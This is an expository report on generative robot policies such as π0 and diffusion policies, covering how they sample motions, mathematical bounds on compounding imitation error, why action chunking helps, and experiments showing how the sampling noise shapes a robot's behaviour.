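# Generative robot policies: why their actions are hard to predict and correct, and how their safety can be assured

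## How a generative policy moves a robot

A generative robot policy is a neural network that samples a robot's next movements, much as an image generator samples a picture. It takes in camera images, joint readings and usually a written instruction, and outputs numbers that a motor controller can follow. As of the end of 2026, companies run such policies on two-armed machines, humanoids and at least one wheel loader.

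Most robots at work today follow a path that an engineer wrote in advance as a list of positions and speeds. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around five million, and the typical job is something like spray-painting cars. Before a robot arm runs at full speed, the engineer can play the program in a simulator, step through it slowly, measure how far the arm reaches and put a fence just beyond that. Every later cycle follows the same path. A generative policy instead computes the path piece by piece while the robot is already moving, from whatever the cameras show at that moment. Before the run, the engineer can inspect only the network itself, and nobody can read a path off its weights.

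### Learning from demonstrations

The usual way to train a policy is imitation learning. People steer a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands, and the network learns to produce similar commands from similar images. The simplest version is called behaviour cloning. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) trained their policy on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, including recordings of 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups, and then tuned it on smaller, cleaner sets of demonstrations. They used both kinds because clean demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a network trained only on them would have little chance to learn how to recover from one. Nothing in this kind of training refers to injury, so the network can learn to keep clear of people's hands only to the extent that the demonstrations show it.

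A generative policy learns a distribution over actions for each observation and draws one sample from it. The textbook reason for this is that a network trained to output a single answer with the smallest squared error against the demonstrations learns their average. If half the demonstrators go around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the cup. A generative policy instead samples one of the two paths.

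That account is probably not the main reason these policies work. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared generative policies with plain regression networks of the same architectures on 28 standard benchmarks. The two performed about equally on most tasks, and the generative policies did better only on a few that demand high precision, such as tight insertions. The researchers attribute that advantage to computing the action in several supervised steps, with noise added during training. They found little sign that the policies had learned separate "left" and "right" options. Companies still build generative policies despite these results.

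### One control cycle

π0, a policy built by Black and colleagues, is a good example of how these policies work, and many newer systems use the same basic method. Each cycle starts with an observation, which consists of two or three colour images, the text instruction and the current joint angles. A vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters, pretrained on images and text from the web, processes the images and the instruction once.

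Next the computer draws Gaussian noise, a block of random numbers with one row for each of the next 50 actions. As a motion it would be meaningless. A smaller network, the "action expert", then computes how to change those numbers, and the computer follows its output from noise to a usable motion:

$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = v(a, o, \tau), \qquad a(0) = z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Here *a* is the whole block of actions, *o* the observation, *z* the initial noise and *v* the learned velocity field. The variable τ runs from 0 to 1 during the computation and does not represent physical time. In practice the computer takes ten steps of size 0.1. At each step it replaces *a* with *a* + 0.1·*v*(*a*, *o*, τ), and the value of *a* at τ = 1 is the motion.

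The network learns the velocity field by flow matching. In training, a demonstrated block of actions *A* is mixed with noise *z* to get τ*A* + (1 − τ)*z*, and the network learns to output *A* − *z*, the straight line from the noise to the demonstration. At run time the network has no *A*, so the best it can output is the average of *A* − *z* over all the demonstrations that fit the half-formed block. At τ = 0 the block is pure noise and fits every demonstration for that observation equally well, so a single step from τ = 0 to τ = 1 would land on their average, the same answer regression gives. Short steps help because the block fits fewer demonstrations as it takes shape.

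Using ten steps is conventional, but some policies use fewer. *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses four steps for a policy with 552 billion parameters. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses only one, starting from the ten actions the robot has just carried out.

A low-level controller then carries out the policy's commands. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) mentions two common types: PID control, a feedback rule that pushes a joint harder the further and longer it is off target, and model-predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the next stretch of motion using a model of the robot. A PID controller closes the gap between the commanded and measured positions without assessing whether the commanded position was a good choice.

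The only random step in this cycle is the draw of *z*. Pan and colleagues point out that the resulting action is a deterministic function of the initial noise and the observation. If an engineer fixes the sampler (the network, the number of steps and the integration rule) and saves *z* and the observation, the policy will produce the same motion again, apart from rounding differences between computer chips. This helps engineers reconstruct an accident, but it is much less useful for predicting one. Even if the engineer removes chance from the policy by setting *z* to zero, the action ten seconds into a task can't be computed in advance, because it depends on a camera image that will be affected by what the robot and everyone else in the room do before then.

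### What an action chunk commits the robot to

Roboticists call the block of actions from one such cycle an action chunk. The prediction horizon is the number of actions in the chunk, and the execution horizon is the number the robot carries out before switching to the next chunk. At 50 actions a second, a 50-action chunk commits the robot to one second of motion unless something replaces the chunk. Chunks of about a second are common. *RoboQuest* (2026) uses chunks of 20 actions at 20 actions a second, and *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026) uses chunks of 50 actions that last 1.2 seconds.

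Black and colleagues ran each chunk open-loop, meaning that new images could not alter it once it had begun. Their 50-hertz robots started a new chunk after 25 actions, or half a second, and their slower arms after 16 actions, or 0.8 seconds. If a person reaches across the table just after the camera takes a frame, the hand won't appear in the policy's input until the next frame, up to half a second later on the 50-hertz robots. An arm moving at half a metre a second travels 25 centimetres in that time, and computing the next chunk adds further delay.

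Speed is one reason a policy predicts a chunk of actions at a time instead of making a new observation before each action. A robot running at 50 hertz needs an action every 20 milliseconds, and one full pass of π0 took 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Pan and colleagues add that chunks work better on complex tasks. Blending overlapping chunks is a possible compromise, but it made performance worse when Black and colleagues tried it. A robot can also compute its next chunk while it carries out the current one. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that someone then has to decide when a new observation should override a sequence already under way.

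### The kinds of policy in use at the end of 2026

The modern line starts with *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier robot-learning methods on 15 tasks. A diffusion policy also begins with noise, but at each step it subtracts the network's estimate of the noise that remains, and usually adds a little fresh noise back. *Optimizing Active Perception for Learning Simultaneous Viewpoint Selection and Manipulation* (2024) writes the step as

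$$A^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A^{k} - \gamma\,\epsilon_\theta(O, A^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)\right)$$

An engineer who wants to reproduce a motion from such a sampler must save all of these draws, because the first alone no longer determines the motion. According to *STEP* (2026), good action sequences typically take nearly 100 such steps, which is slow for a robot that has to react.

Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, add an action generator to a large model already trained on images and text. π0 was an early VLA that used flow matching, and ScaleVLA is a much larger related model. Older VLAs output actions as tokens, the way a chatbot outputs words. Google DeepMind's current Gemini Robotics models are also VLAs. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes one that controls the whole body of a humanoid, Apptronik's Apollo 2, including its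 legs and fingers. A successor followed on 10 November, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as the company's most capable.

World-action models predict both what the cameras will see and what the robot should do. Zhang and colleagues sort them into four designs. The first generates a video of the future and then works out actions that would bring it about. The second passes the video model's internal features to an action predictor without producing a finished video. The third generates video and actions together, and the fourth uses video prediction only as an extra training task. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 has a mode of the third kind, according to *HWAM* (2026), while Fast-WAM trains on video but generates none when it runs. Companies are also marketing these models. Dyna Robotics (2026), for example, announced one pretrained on over a million hours of first-person human video.

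A supervisor cannot rely on the predicted video to check an action before the robot moves. Several of these designs produce no video, partly because generating future images takes computing time, as *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) notes. When there is a video, it can look convincing but show dynamics that would fail on a real robot. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that physical understanding across the leading video generators is poor and uncorrelated with visual realism. Generating many candidate futures and picking the best also carries a risk, because every extra candidate is another chance for a scoring error to select a bad action, as *Agentic Robotics* (2026) explains.

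In the newest arrangement, a general frontier model looks at camera images and steers the arm by calling functions, without a robot-specific action network. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) includes the prompt for a demonstration in which Google's model sets a fallen mug upright and puts a napkin inside. The model can call `look_at`, `grasp`, `goto`, `move_by` and a handful of other functions, each with explicit coordinates or distances. It gets a new picture from the wrist camera after every turn, and the prompt includes an instruction to look again if a grasp fails. A coarse attempt takes two to four calls, and a delicate one takes eight to twenty. Moving this way is slow, but it makes a real difference to safety because a person or a program can read a `goto` call and its target, and refuse it, before the arm moves.

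Developers combine these approaches. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a reasoning model that plans a task lasting several minutes, calls tools and leaves the movement to whichever VLA it is paired with. Someone who reads the plan can therefore predict little about the joint angles the VLA will produce.

Deployment is real but thin. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0, opened a paid-for-by-nobody-yet kind of market in October 2026

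Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers tune and run its models through a beta service, and later that month Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reported that the company was seeking new investment. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader in Utah filling a dump truck on a commercial job with nobody in the cab, as well as applications in other countries, including Japan and Switzerland. Most of these robots received their actions from cloud servers, and some had trouble with the network connection. Google DeepMind offers its Gemini Robotics 2 VLA only to early-access partners.

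Homes are harder for robots. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports results from the humanoid maker Figure, whose robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in, with tasks such as folding towels and making beds. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%. This is fast progress, but nearly half the trials were still unfinished. Humanoid shipments are growing anyway, from about 2,500 in 2024 to a projected total of around 82,000 in 2026, according to figures cited by Rachman and colleagues.

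### Foreseeing an action, changing it, and ruling out harm

Arguments about the safety of these robots often confuse three questions: whether anyone can foresee an action, whether anything can change it in time, and whether anyone can rule out harm. Answering one does not answer the others. A factory press moves predictably, but it may be impossible to stop mid-stroke. A very light arm behind a fence can be unpredictable and hurt no one. A robot can also do exactly what everyone expected and still put someone in danger, for example by handing a one-year-old an uncut blueberry, which is a choking hazard (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*).

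An engineer who wants to foresee a robot's motion wants to compute its path, while a bystander wants the motion to match what the robot seems to be trying to do. Sinha and colleagues use "predictability" only for the bystander's sense. Evidence about the engineer's sense comes from theorems about how small errors grow during a run, and from experiments that repeat a task from the same starting point and compare the rollouts (complete runs of a policy on a task). Foresight also depends heavily on whether a scene is out of distribution, that is, unlike the training data.

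Whether a correction can arrive in time depends on reaction time, which runs from an unexpected event to the first movement that takes the event into account. Reaction time is longer than inference latency, the time from sending an observation to the model to receiving its actions, because it also includes the wait for the next camera frame and for new actions to replace the old chunk. Timing also matters in tests of failure detectors, which watch a policy during a run and raise an alarm when failure seems likely. An alarm that comes after the failure, such as a dropped glass, is no help. Many designers set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a method that uses past runs to bound the rate of false alarms, provided that new runs resemble the old ones. A failure detector does not change the robot's motion, but a safety filter, which sits between the policy and the motors, alters or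 replaces any action that would break a stated limit.

Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time will make 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements. Whether any of those mistakes injures someone depends on the robot's speed and force, what its gripper holds and who is nearby, so injury measurements, accident reports and trial statistics all matter. When engineers can write a limit as a forbidden set of positions, speeds or forces, they can use methods that mathematicians have developed over decades, and a proof about a safety filter can be strong evidence. These methods are harder to apply to hazards that depend on context. A knife placed among toys is dangerous because of what the objects are and who plays there, however gently the arm sets it down, and Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such cases. Researchers test for these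 hazards with harmful instructions and staged household scenes. Regulators and certifiers look for safety functions, such as an emergency stop that engineers build and rate separately from the task software, and for a safety case, which is a written argument with evidence that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

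## Mathematical results on how small errors grow

When a learned policy makes a small mistake, the robot moves slightly off the path a demonstrator would have taken. The next camera image then differs slightly from the training images, so the next action tends to be worse and to push the robot further off. Roboticists call this compounding error. A policy can match the demonstrators almost perfectly on held-out recordings and still drift when it runs the robot, because a person was keeping the robot on course in the recordings.

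### A model with one number

Suppose each action multiplies the arm's existing distance from the demonstrated path by a number *a*, and adds 1 millimetre of new error:

$$e(t+1) = a\,e(t) + 1\ \text{mm}, \qquad e(0) = 0$$

With *a* = 0.9, the error settles at 10 mm, where each step removes a tenth of the error, or 1 mm, and adds 1 mm. With *a* = 1.1, the error is 16 mm after ten steps and 57 mm after twenty, and it passes a metre at step 49. A robot that takes 50 actions a second reaches that step in just under a second.

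More accurate copying reduces the new error at each step but may not change *a*. If the new error falls from 1 mm to 0.1 mm per step, the total error of the arm with *a* = 0.9 settles at 1 mm. The total error of the arm with *a* = 1.1 still passes a metre, but at step 73 instead of step 49, about half a second later.

The value of *a* can exceed 1 even on a well-built arm, whose motor controller keeps pulling it towards the commanded position, because the policy computes its commands from where the arm is now. With the controller alone, *a* might be 0.9, so a 10 mm error would shrink to 9 mm. But if an arm that is 10 mm too far left leads the policy to command another 2 mm to the left, the next error is 9 + 2 = 11 mm, and *a* is 1.1. Demonstrations in which the arm never left the path don't show how to respond when it does. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) describes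 a similar loop in diffusion policies that rely on the robot's own joint readings. The policy's earlier actions produced those readings, so its past estimates become part of its input.

### Discrete actions and expert corrections

The classic bound is for policies whose actions either match the expert's or don't. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered a policy that differs from the expert with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's extra cost over *T* steps is at most

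$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \le T^2\varepsilon$$

The policy has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and after that it may get every remaining step wrong, making up to *T* mistakes in total. For a 500-step task and a rate of one mistake per 10,000 steps, the expected number of mistakes is at most 25. If mistakes did not lead to more mistakes, the expected number would be 0.05. In some problems, the number of mistakes does grow with the square of *T*, so no general proof can rule this out.

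Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds, gradually shifting control from the expert to the learner. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) turned this into a simpler method called DAgger. The policy runs, the expert labels each state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the policy trains again on everything collected so far.

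DAgger was tested on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the policy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the training data had no examples of getting unstuck.

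DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate on the policy's own states and *u* is the most that one mistake can add to that cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with *T*. When a mistake is irreversible, such as knocking a glass off a table, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is no better than before. Using DAgger on a physical robot also requires letting a half-trained policy make mistakes so that someone can correct them.

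### The exponential bound for continuous actions

Motor commands are real numbers, and a policy will almost never output exactly the expert's number. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give an example in which a learner that sees *n* exact samples of a curve can come within about 1/*n* of the curve and still miss the exact value at every new point. If each output is counted only as right or wrong, the error rate ε is 100%, and the *T*²ε bound becomes useless.

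They therefore measured distance instead. In their setting, the robot and its surroundings have a state *x*, the command is *u*, and the next state is *f*(*x*, *u*). The learner doesn't know *f*. It gets *n* recordings, each *H* steps long, of an expert who always gives the same command in the same state, and it can't ask for corrections or try out commands. Training error is the distance between the learner's commands and the expert's, summed over the expert's runs. Execution error is how much worse the learner's runs score than the expert's.

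Simchowitz and colleagues then assumed a very forgiving robot. Exponential stability, in their definition, means that for any two starting states and any two sequences of commands,

$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|, \qquad \rho < 1$$

This means that the effect of any nudge to the state or to a command shrinks by a constant factor at each step. They required this both of the robot alone and of the robot with the expert in control.

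Even so, they constructed families of problems in which some learner achieves a training error of at most *C*₁ε_n, while every learner that returns a "simple" policy faces at least one robot on which

$$\text{execution error} \;\ge\; C_2 \min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

Here ε_n shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. A simple policy responds smoothly to the current state alone, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state. *L* and *M* limit how steeply and how abruptly its response can change. In the paper's notation, execution error can be exp(Ω(*H*)) times the training error, which means at least *e*^{cH} times for some fixed *c* > 0. The factor 1.05^H doubles about every 14 steps, so 14 more steps offset the benefit of halving the training error, until the execution error reaches the cap on the right.

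The bound applies to any training method in which the learner can't interact further, including behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning from recorded data with a known cost. A companion theorem shows that errors of this size occur with a probability that does not shrink as *H* grows, so a few rare runs do not account for the bound.

### Two robots that the demonstrations cannot tell apart

The core of the proof is a pair of small systems. Setting the free parameter in the construction to 0.4 gives two robots, each with a state of two numbers (*p*, *q*) and commands (*u*, *v*):

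$$\text{Robot 1:}\quad p' = 1.4p + 0.6q + u, \qquad q' = -0.6p + 0.2q + v$$
$$\text{Robot 2:}\quad p' = -0.9p + 0.6q + u, \qquad q' = 0.2q + v$$

With no commands, *p* and *q* settle to zero on both robots. On robot 1, *p* would grow by 40% a step on its own, but a large *p* lowers *q*, which then reduces *p*. Each robot has its own expert, who brings *p* to zero and cuts *q* to a fifth of its value in one step. Robot 1's expert uses *u* = −1.4*p* − 0.6*q* and *v* = 0.6*p*, while robot 2's uses *u* = 0.9*p* − 0.6*q* and *v* = 0. If the demonstrations all start with *p* = 0, both experts give *u* = −0.6*q* and *v* = 0, so the recordings are identical.

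A learner that copies −0.6*q* cancels the effect of *q* on *p*, which was the only thing that kept *p* from growing on robot 1. The change in *p* now depends on how the learner responds to *p* itself. If the learner applies *u* = *kp* − 0.6*q*, each step multiplies *p* by 1.4 + *k* on robot 1 and by −0.9 + *k* on robot 2, and the demonstrations contain no information about *k*. Robot 1 is stable only for *k* between −2.4 and −0.4, and robot 2 only for *k* between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of *k* stabilises both. The best compromise, *k* = −0.25, multiplies the size of *p* by 1.15 per step on either robot, so a 1 mm error grows to more than a metre in 50 steps.

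So a robot that is stable on its own and with its expert can become unstable with a faithful copy of that expert. Sending no commands would be safe on both robots, but it would not imitate the expert. A learner with access to *f* could choose a suitable *k*.

The full proof also needs something to push *p* away from zero, so half the runs start in a separate region where the right command follows a complicated curve. The learner can only approximate this curve, and its error of about ε_n moves *p* away from zero one step later. Smoothness matters because a smooth policy behaves almost like the linear rule above when *p* and *q* are small.

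Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the construction. During training, the behaviour-cloned policy's error fell on held-out demonstrations but rose in rollouts. Random commands did better than all the learned policies.

### What escapes the bound and what does not

This construction requires all of the conditions on simple policies. Suppose a robot multiplies its state by either +2 or −2 at each step, and the learner doesn't know which. A policy that depends on time can command −2*x* on one step and +2*x* on the next. One of these commands cancels the state exactly, so the error never grows more than fourfold. A non-smooth policy can do something similar without depending on time, by switching sign abruptly according to how large *x* is.

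A third policy picks +2*x* or −2*x* by coin toss, so its randomness depends on the state. Each toss either removes the error or quadruples it. After ten steps, the chance that any error remains is 1 in 1,024, but any remaining error is about a million times its original size. If the analysis caps the penalty for a single run, the average penalty looks acceptable, but the rare run matters more to someone standing next to the robot. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that smooth policies with a broad range of state-dependent randomness still do badly on the problem they constructed, because these policies make unlikely but very large errors.

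Diffusion and flow-matching policies can have this kind of randomness. In the simulations, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning, and the exponential growth disappeared with action chunks. But sampling alone probably doesn't give real policies much protection, since Pan and colleagues found little sign that these policies learn separate options to choose between.

Widely spread data also helps. If the expert is smooth and its states vary smoothly in every direction, the execution error of plain behaviour cloning grows only roughly in proportion to *H*. This holds even if the robot is unstable on its own, as long as the expert stabilises it.

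Without such data, every method can fail on an unstable robot. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed robots that are stable only while the expert controls them. On these robots, the error grows as 2^H whatever the policy, even if it uses memory, randomness or abrupt responses. A humanoid that topples without constant balancing seems similar. The proof requires the robot's state to have a fairly large number of dimensions, at least 56 for a 500-step task.

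### Why chunking helps

Executing a series of actions without checking the camera can prevent errors from growing exponentially, as Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. This works because the robot's own stability has time to reduce errors before the policy responds again.

The earlier arm with *a* = 1.1 is an example. Without the policy, it keeps 0.9 of its error at each step, and the policy adds 0.2 of the error it measures. If the policy instead measures the error once and computes a whole chunk as if the error halved at each step, its actions add 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on times the original error. The error is then 1.03 times the original after three steps, 0.95 times after four and 0.52 times after ten, so chunks of four or more actions make this arm stable.

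Under the theorem's conditions, execution error is at most a constant times training error, however long the task. The robot must be exponentially stable without the policy, and the policy's output must not change too sharply with its input. The policy must also be stable on the model of the robot that its chunks imply, even if that model is wrong. Finally, the robot must execute enough of each chunk, so predicting 20 actions and executing only one gives no protection. The number of actions it must execute grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants. This helps keep chunks short, and long chunks delay the robot's reactions.

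Robot arms that follow position commands through a low-level controller often meet the stability condition. In a simulated tool-hanging task with such an arm, Zhang and colleagues found that executing slightly longer action chunks made the arm succeed much more often. On a simulated running robot, which lacks that stability, chunking made performance much worse.

For unstable robots, Zhang and colleagues proposed changing the demonstrations. They add small random disturbances to the expert's commands before these reach the motors, but record the commands the expert intended. The learner trains on these demonstrations, which include recoveries from errors, together with ordinary ones. If the dynamics are smooth and the expert stabilises the robot, the error bound grows linearly with task length, and the method needs no rounds of correction. On simulated running tasks, the method matched DAgger.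 Recording the disturbed commands instead ruined the policy. Zhang and colleagues caution that uniform random disturbances may be unsuitable for very dexterous work.

Two replies from August 2026 dispute how much of chunking's success this explains. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested "delayed" policies, which compute a new action at every step but from an observation several steps old. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so if chunking worked by reducing the number of decisions, delay shouldn't help. These are the success rates, in per cent, with the chunk length and delay chosen separately for best results:

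| Simulated task set | Newest observation, one action | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

Their theory supports this. For smooth, deterministic dynamics, using chunks of *k* actions or a delay of *k* steps reduces the worst-case factor from 2^H to (*k* + 1)^{H/k}. An older observation looks more like the training data because less error had built up when it was made. Where fixed delay performs worse than chunking, as in Tool Hang, Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difference to chunking also combining predictions made from observations of different ages, much as averaging several models does. Mixing delays at random closes most of the gap.

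Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, put more weight on human habits. People pause, and the last two frames don't show how long a pause has lasted, so a policy that receives only those frames may hover indefinitely. Executing a chunk of actions carries it through the pause. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the human with experts whose actions depended only on what the policy could observe, policies that replanned after every action performed best or nearly best on all four simulated tasks. Compounding error did appear in a furniture-assembly task with only 100 demonstrations, where executing four actions at a time worked best. With 200 or more, it had little effect on the best chunk length. Three rounds of expert corrections also had little effect on that length. Giving the policy a longer memory removed most of the need for long chunks. With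 1,000 demonstrations, long-memory policies that executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, against 90.6% for the best short-memory policy.

### How far the theorems apply to real robots

The lower bounds are worst-case results, proving that some robot exists on which every learner of a given kind fails. The 1.05 comes from the construction used in the proof, so it can't be converted into a failure rate for a real robot. Errors probably grow much more slowly in many real tasks. Lazzati and colleagues note that the growth is only quadratic in *H* if an arm goes almost exactly where each command sends it, and Zeng and colleagues' best policies would have done badly if errors had been multiplying at every step.

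The theorems rule out a safety argument based on training error alone. Two robots can produce the same recordings and the same low training error, yet the same policy can be harmless on one and unstable on the other. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues conclude from the experimental literature that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot will encounter. They add that imitation has solved tasks that competing reinforcement-learning methods could not, so a failure is a reason to examine the data and the chunk length before blaming imitation itself.

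*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that when the expert is noisy, any method that learns only from recordings can suffer exponential dependence on task length. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) seeks guarantees by rounding continuous commands to a finite set, as token-based policies do, while limiting the rounding error. This error must be limited because Simchowitz and colleagues' bound implies that rounding errors can also compound exponentially. Corrections help outside robotics too. For a model of plasma control, *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that training on the learner's own states reduces error growth from exponential to polynomial.

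What matters most is whether *a* is above or below 1, which researchers can estimate by disturbing a robot slightly and watching whether the disturbance shrinks. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) did this for diffusion policies trained on ordinary demonstrations. Disturbances shrank much more often when the system ran without feedback from the policy than when the policy kept responding. In one setting, only 3 to 88 of the sampled moments per task were stable when the policy kept responding, while hundreds were not. The paper concludes that imitation alone is unlikely to produce this stability reliably, and suggests training on disturbed states together with the actions that recover from them.

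## Experiments on how much a policy's actions vary

If someone runs the same policy twice on what looks like the same table, the robot may succeed once and fail once. A common explanation is that the policy has learned several ways to do the task and picks one at random. "Diffusion Policy" (2023) presented this as a main advantage of its method. Demonstrators solve a task in different ways, and different draws of noise should lead the network to different solutions. Roboticists call this variety multimodality, where a mode is a cluster of similar actions, or roughly one strategy.

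Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly contradict this explanation, which implies that an engineer could remove most of the unpredictability by fixing the noise. But some also show that the noise can determine whether a robot succeeds.

### Many samples from one observation

The most direct test is to sample many actions from the policy for the same observation. Pan and colleagues did this in three simulated tasks, at moments when several strategies seemed likely. In Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, they chose a position from which going left and going right were equally good. In Kitchen, they chose the start, when the robot could begin with any of several jobs. In Tool-Hang, they chose the moment before a tight insertion, where the human demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time. The sampled actions formed a single cluster in each task, and in Push-T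 they all went to the same side.

They then ran the tasks from start to finish with three ways of choosing the action:

| Way of choosing the action | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Zero noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Average of 64 sampled actions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

Averaging the samples (last row) lowered the scores by only two to four points compared with random noise. If the samples had belonged to separate strategies, their average would have matched none of them, and the scores would have collapsed.

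The robot's behaviour still differed between runs. In Kitchen, Pan and colleagues ran each policy 1,000 times and counted the different orders in which the robot did its jobs. Policies without any randomness, including plain regression, varied about as much as the randomly sampled one, because what they observed differed between runs. Pan and colleagues suggest that this happens because demonstrations are sparse. A network rarely sees conflicting actions for nearly the same observation, so it can fit both actions by switching sharply between them as the observation changes. Holding the noise constant in the randomly sampled policy would leave most of the variety in place.

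### Strategies that disappear in training

Sparse data can't be the whole explanation, because policies also lose strategies when the data contain them in equal numbers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, started Push-T with the block turned 180 degrees from its target, so that clockwise and anticlockwise pushes were equally good. They trained ten policies, putting each demonstration in the same batch as its mirror image, and ran each policy 50 times. On average, a policy turned the block in its favoured direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten never used the other direction. The favoured direction depended on the random seed used in training.

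This outcome is not inherent to diffusion. Zhang and colleagues also built a reference sampler that computes each denoising step directly from the demonstrations, without a trained network. It used both directions about equally. From 256 draws of noise, it produced actions matching 174 different demonstrated chunks, while the trained networks' actions matched an average of 2.6.

Zhang and colleagues trace the loss to how training pairs each demonstrated action with arbitrary noise. When the noise is strong, examples of both strategies look alike, so the network's best prediction lies between them. The network must learn to separate the two strategies as the noise shrinks, but it learns this badly. When the researchers moved a half-noisy input from one strategy towards the other, the trained network's prediction changed only 5.6% as much as the reference sampler's. A slight bias from training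 is then enough to make nearly every sampled action follow the same strategy.

The same thing happened in other tasks. In two simulated tasks with four equally common strategies, one strategy never appeared in the test runs. On a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, half the demonstrations used the left arm and half the right, but the trained policy used the same arm in every run of a task. This consistency makes the robot easier to predict until somebody retrains it. If the choice of arm depends on the training seed, as the direction did in Push-T, a new version trained on the same data could reach through a space that earlier tests never covered. A policy with only one strategy also has no alternative if that route is blocked.

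Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to match each action in a training batch with nearby noise, so that different strategies start from different regions of the noise. In Push-T, this raised the share of the less-used direction from 2.4% to 35%. With it, the humanoid used each arm half the time, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on the other. The remedy also makes the choice of arm harder for a bystander to anticipate, because the choice depends on a random draw.

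Some ordinary policies do keep several strategies. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (Patil, Biza and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that had to steer a simulated arm past three rows of obstacles. Its demonstrations followed two groups of routes. Across 300 noise vectors, the policy produced routes from both groups, as well as some that no demonstrator had taken.

### When the noise decides the outcome

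Patil and colleagues' main experiment seems to contradict the finding that zero noise does about as well as random noise. They left the network unchanged and searched for the single noise vector that gave the best results when reused for every chunk in every run, instead of drawing new noise each time. The best vector beat ordinary sampling on 46 of 51 tasks. The largest gain was on a simulated task of putting an aubergine in a sink, where success rose from 21% to 100%.

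The gains also appeared on a physical arm, in test runs separate from those used for the search:

| Physical task | Ordinary noise | Best fixed vector | Test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 80% | 98% | 50 |
| Assemble a piston | 60% | 88% | 25 |
| Pick up a banana | 50% | 68% | 50 |
| Push a cup | 40% | 100% | 10 |

The block search also found a vector with which the arm succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts. In a simulated version of block picking, success rates across 400 vectors ranged from about 5% to nearly 100%.

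Another approach is to train a small network to choose new noise for each observation. Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRN*, trained one in simulation and used it on a physical two-armed robot. With ordinary noise, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 policy failed in all ten attempts to put a cube in a bowl and all ten to put a marker in a cup. With the chosen noise, the same policy succeeded six times with the cube and four times with the marker. The policy had evidently learned most of the necessary movements, but ordinary sampling did not produce them.

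Liu and colleagues also studied three world-action models, which start from separate noise for the predicted video and the actions. Redrawing the video noise changed the actions 3.3 to 6.1 times as much as redrawing the action noise. Choosing the video noise well raised the average success rate from 43.0% to 69.2% across ten model-task combinations. An engineer who wants to replay a motion from such a model therefore has to save both the video noise and the action noise.

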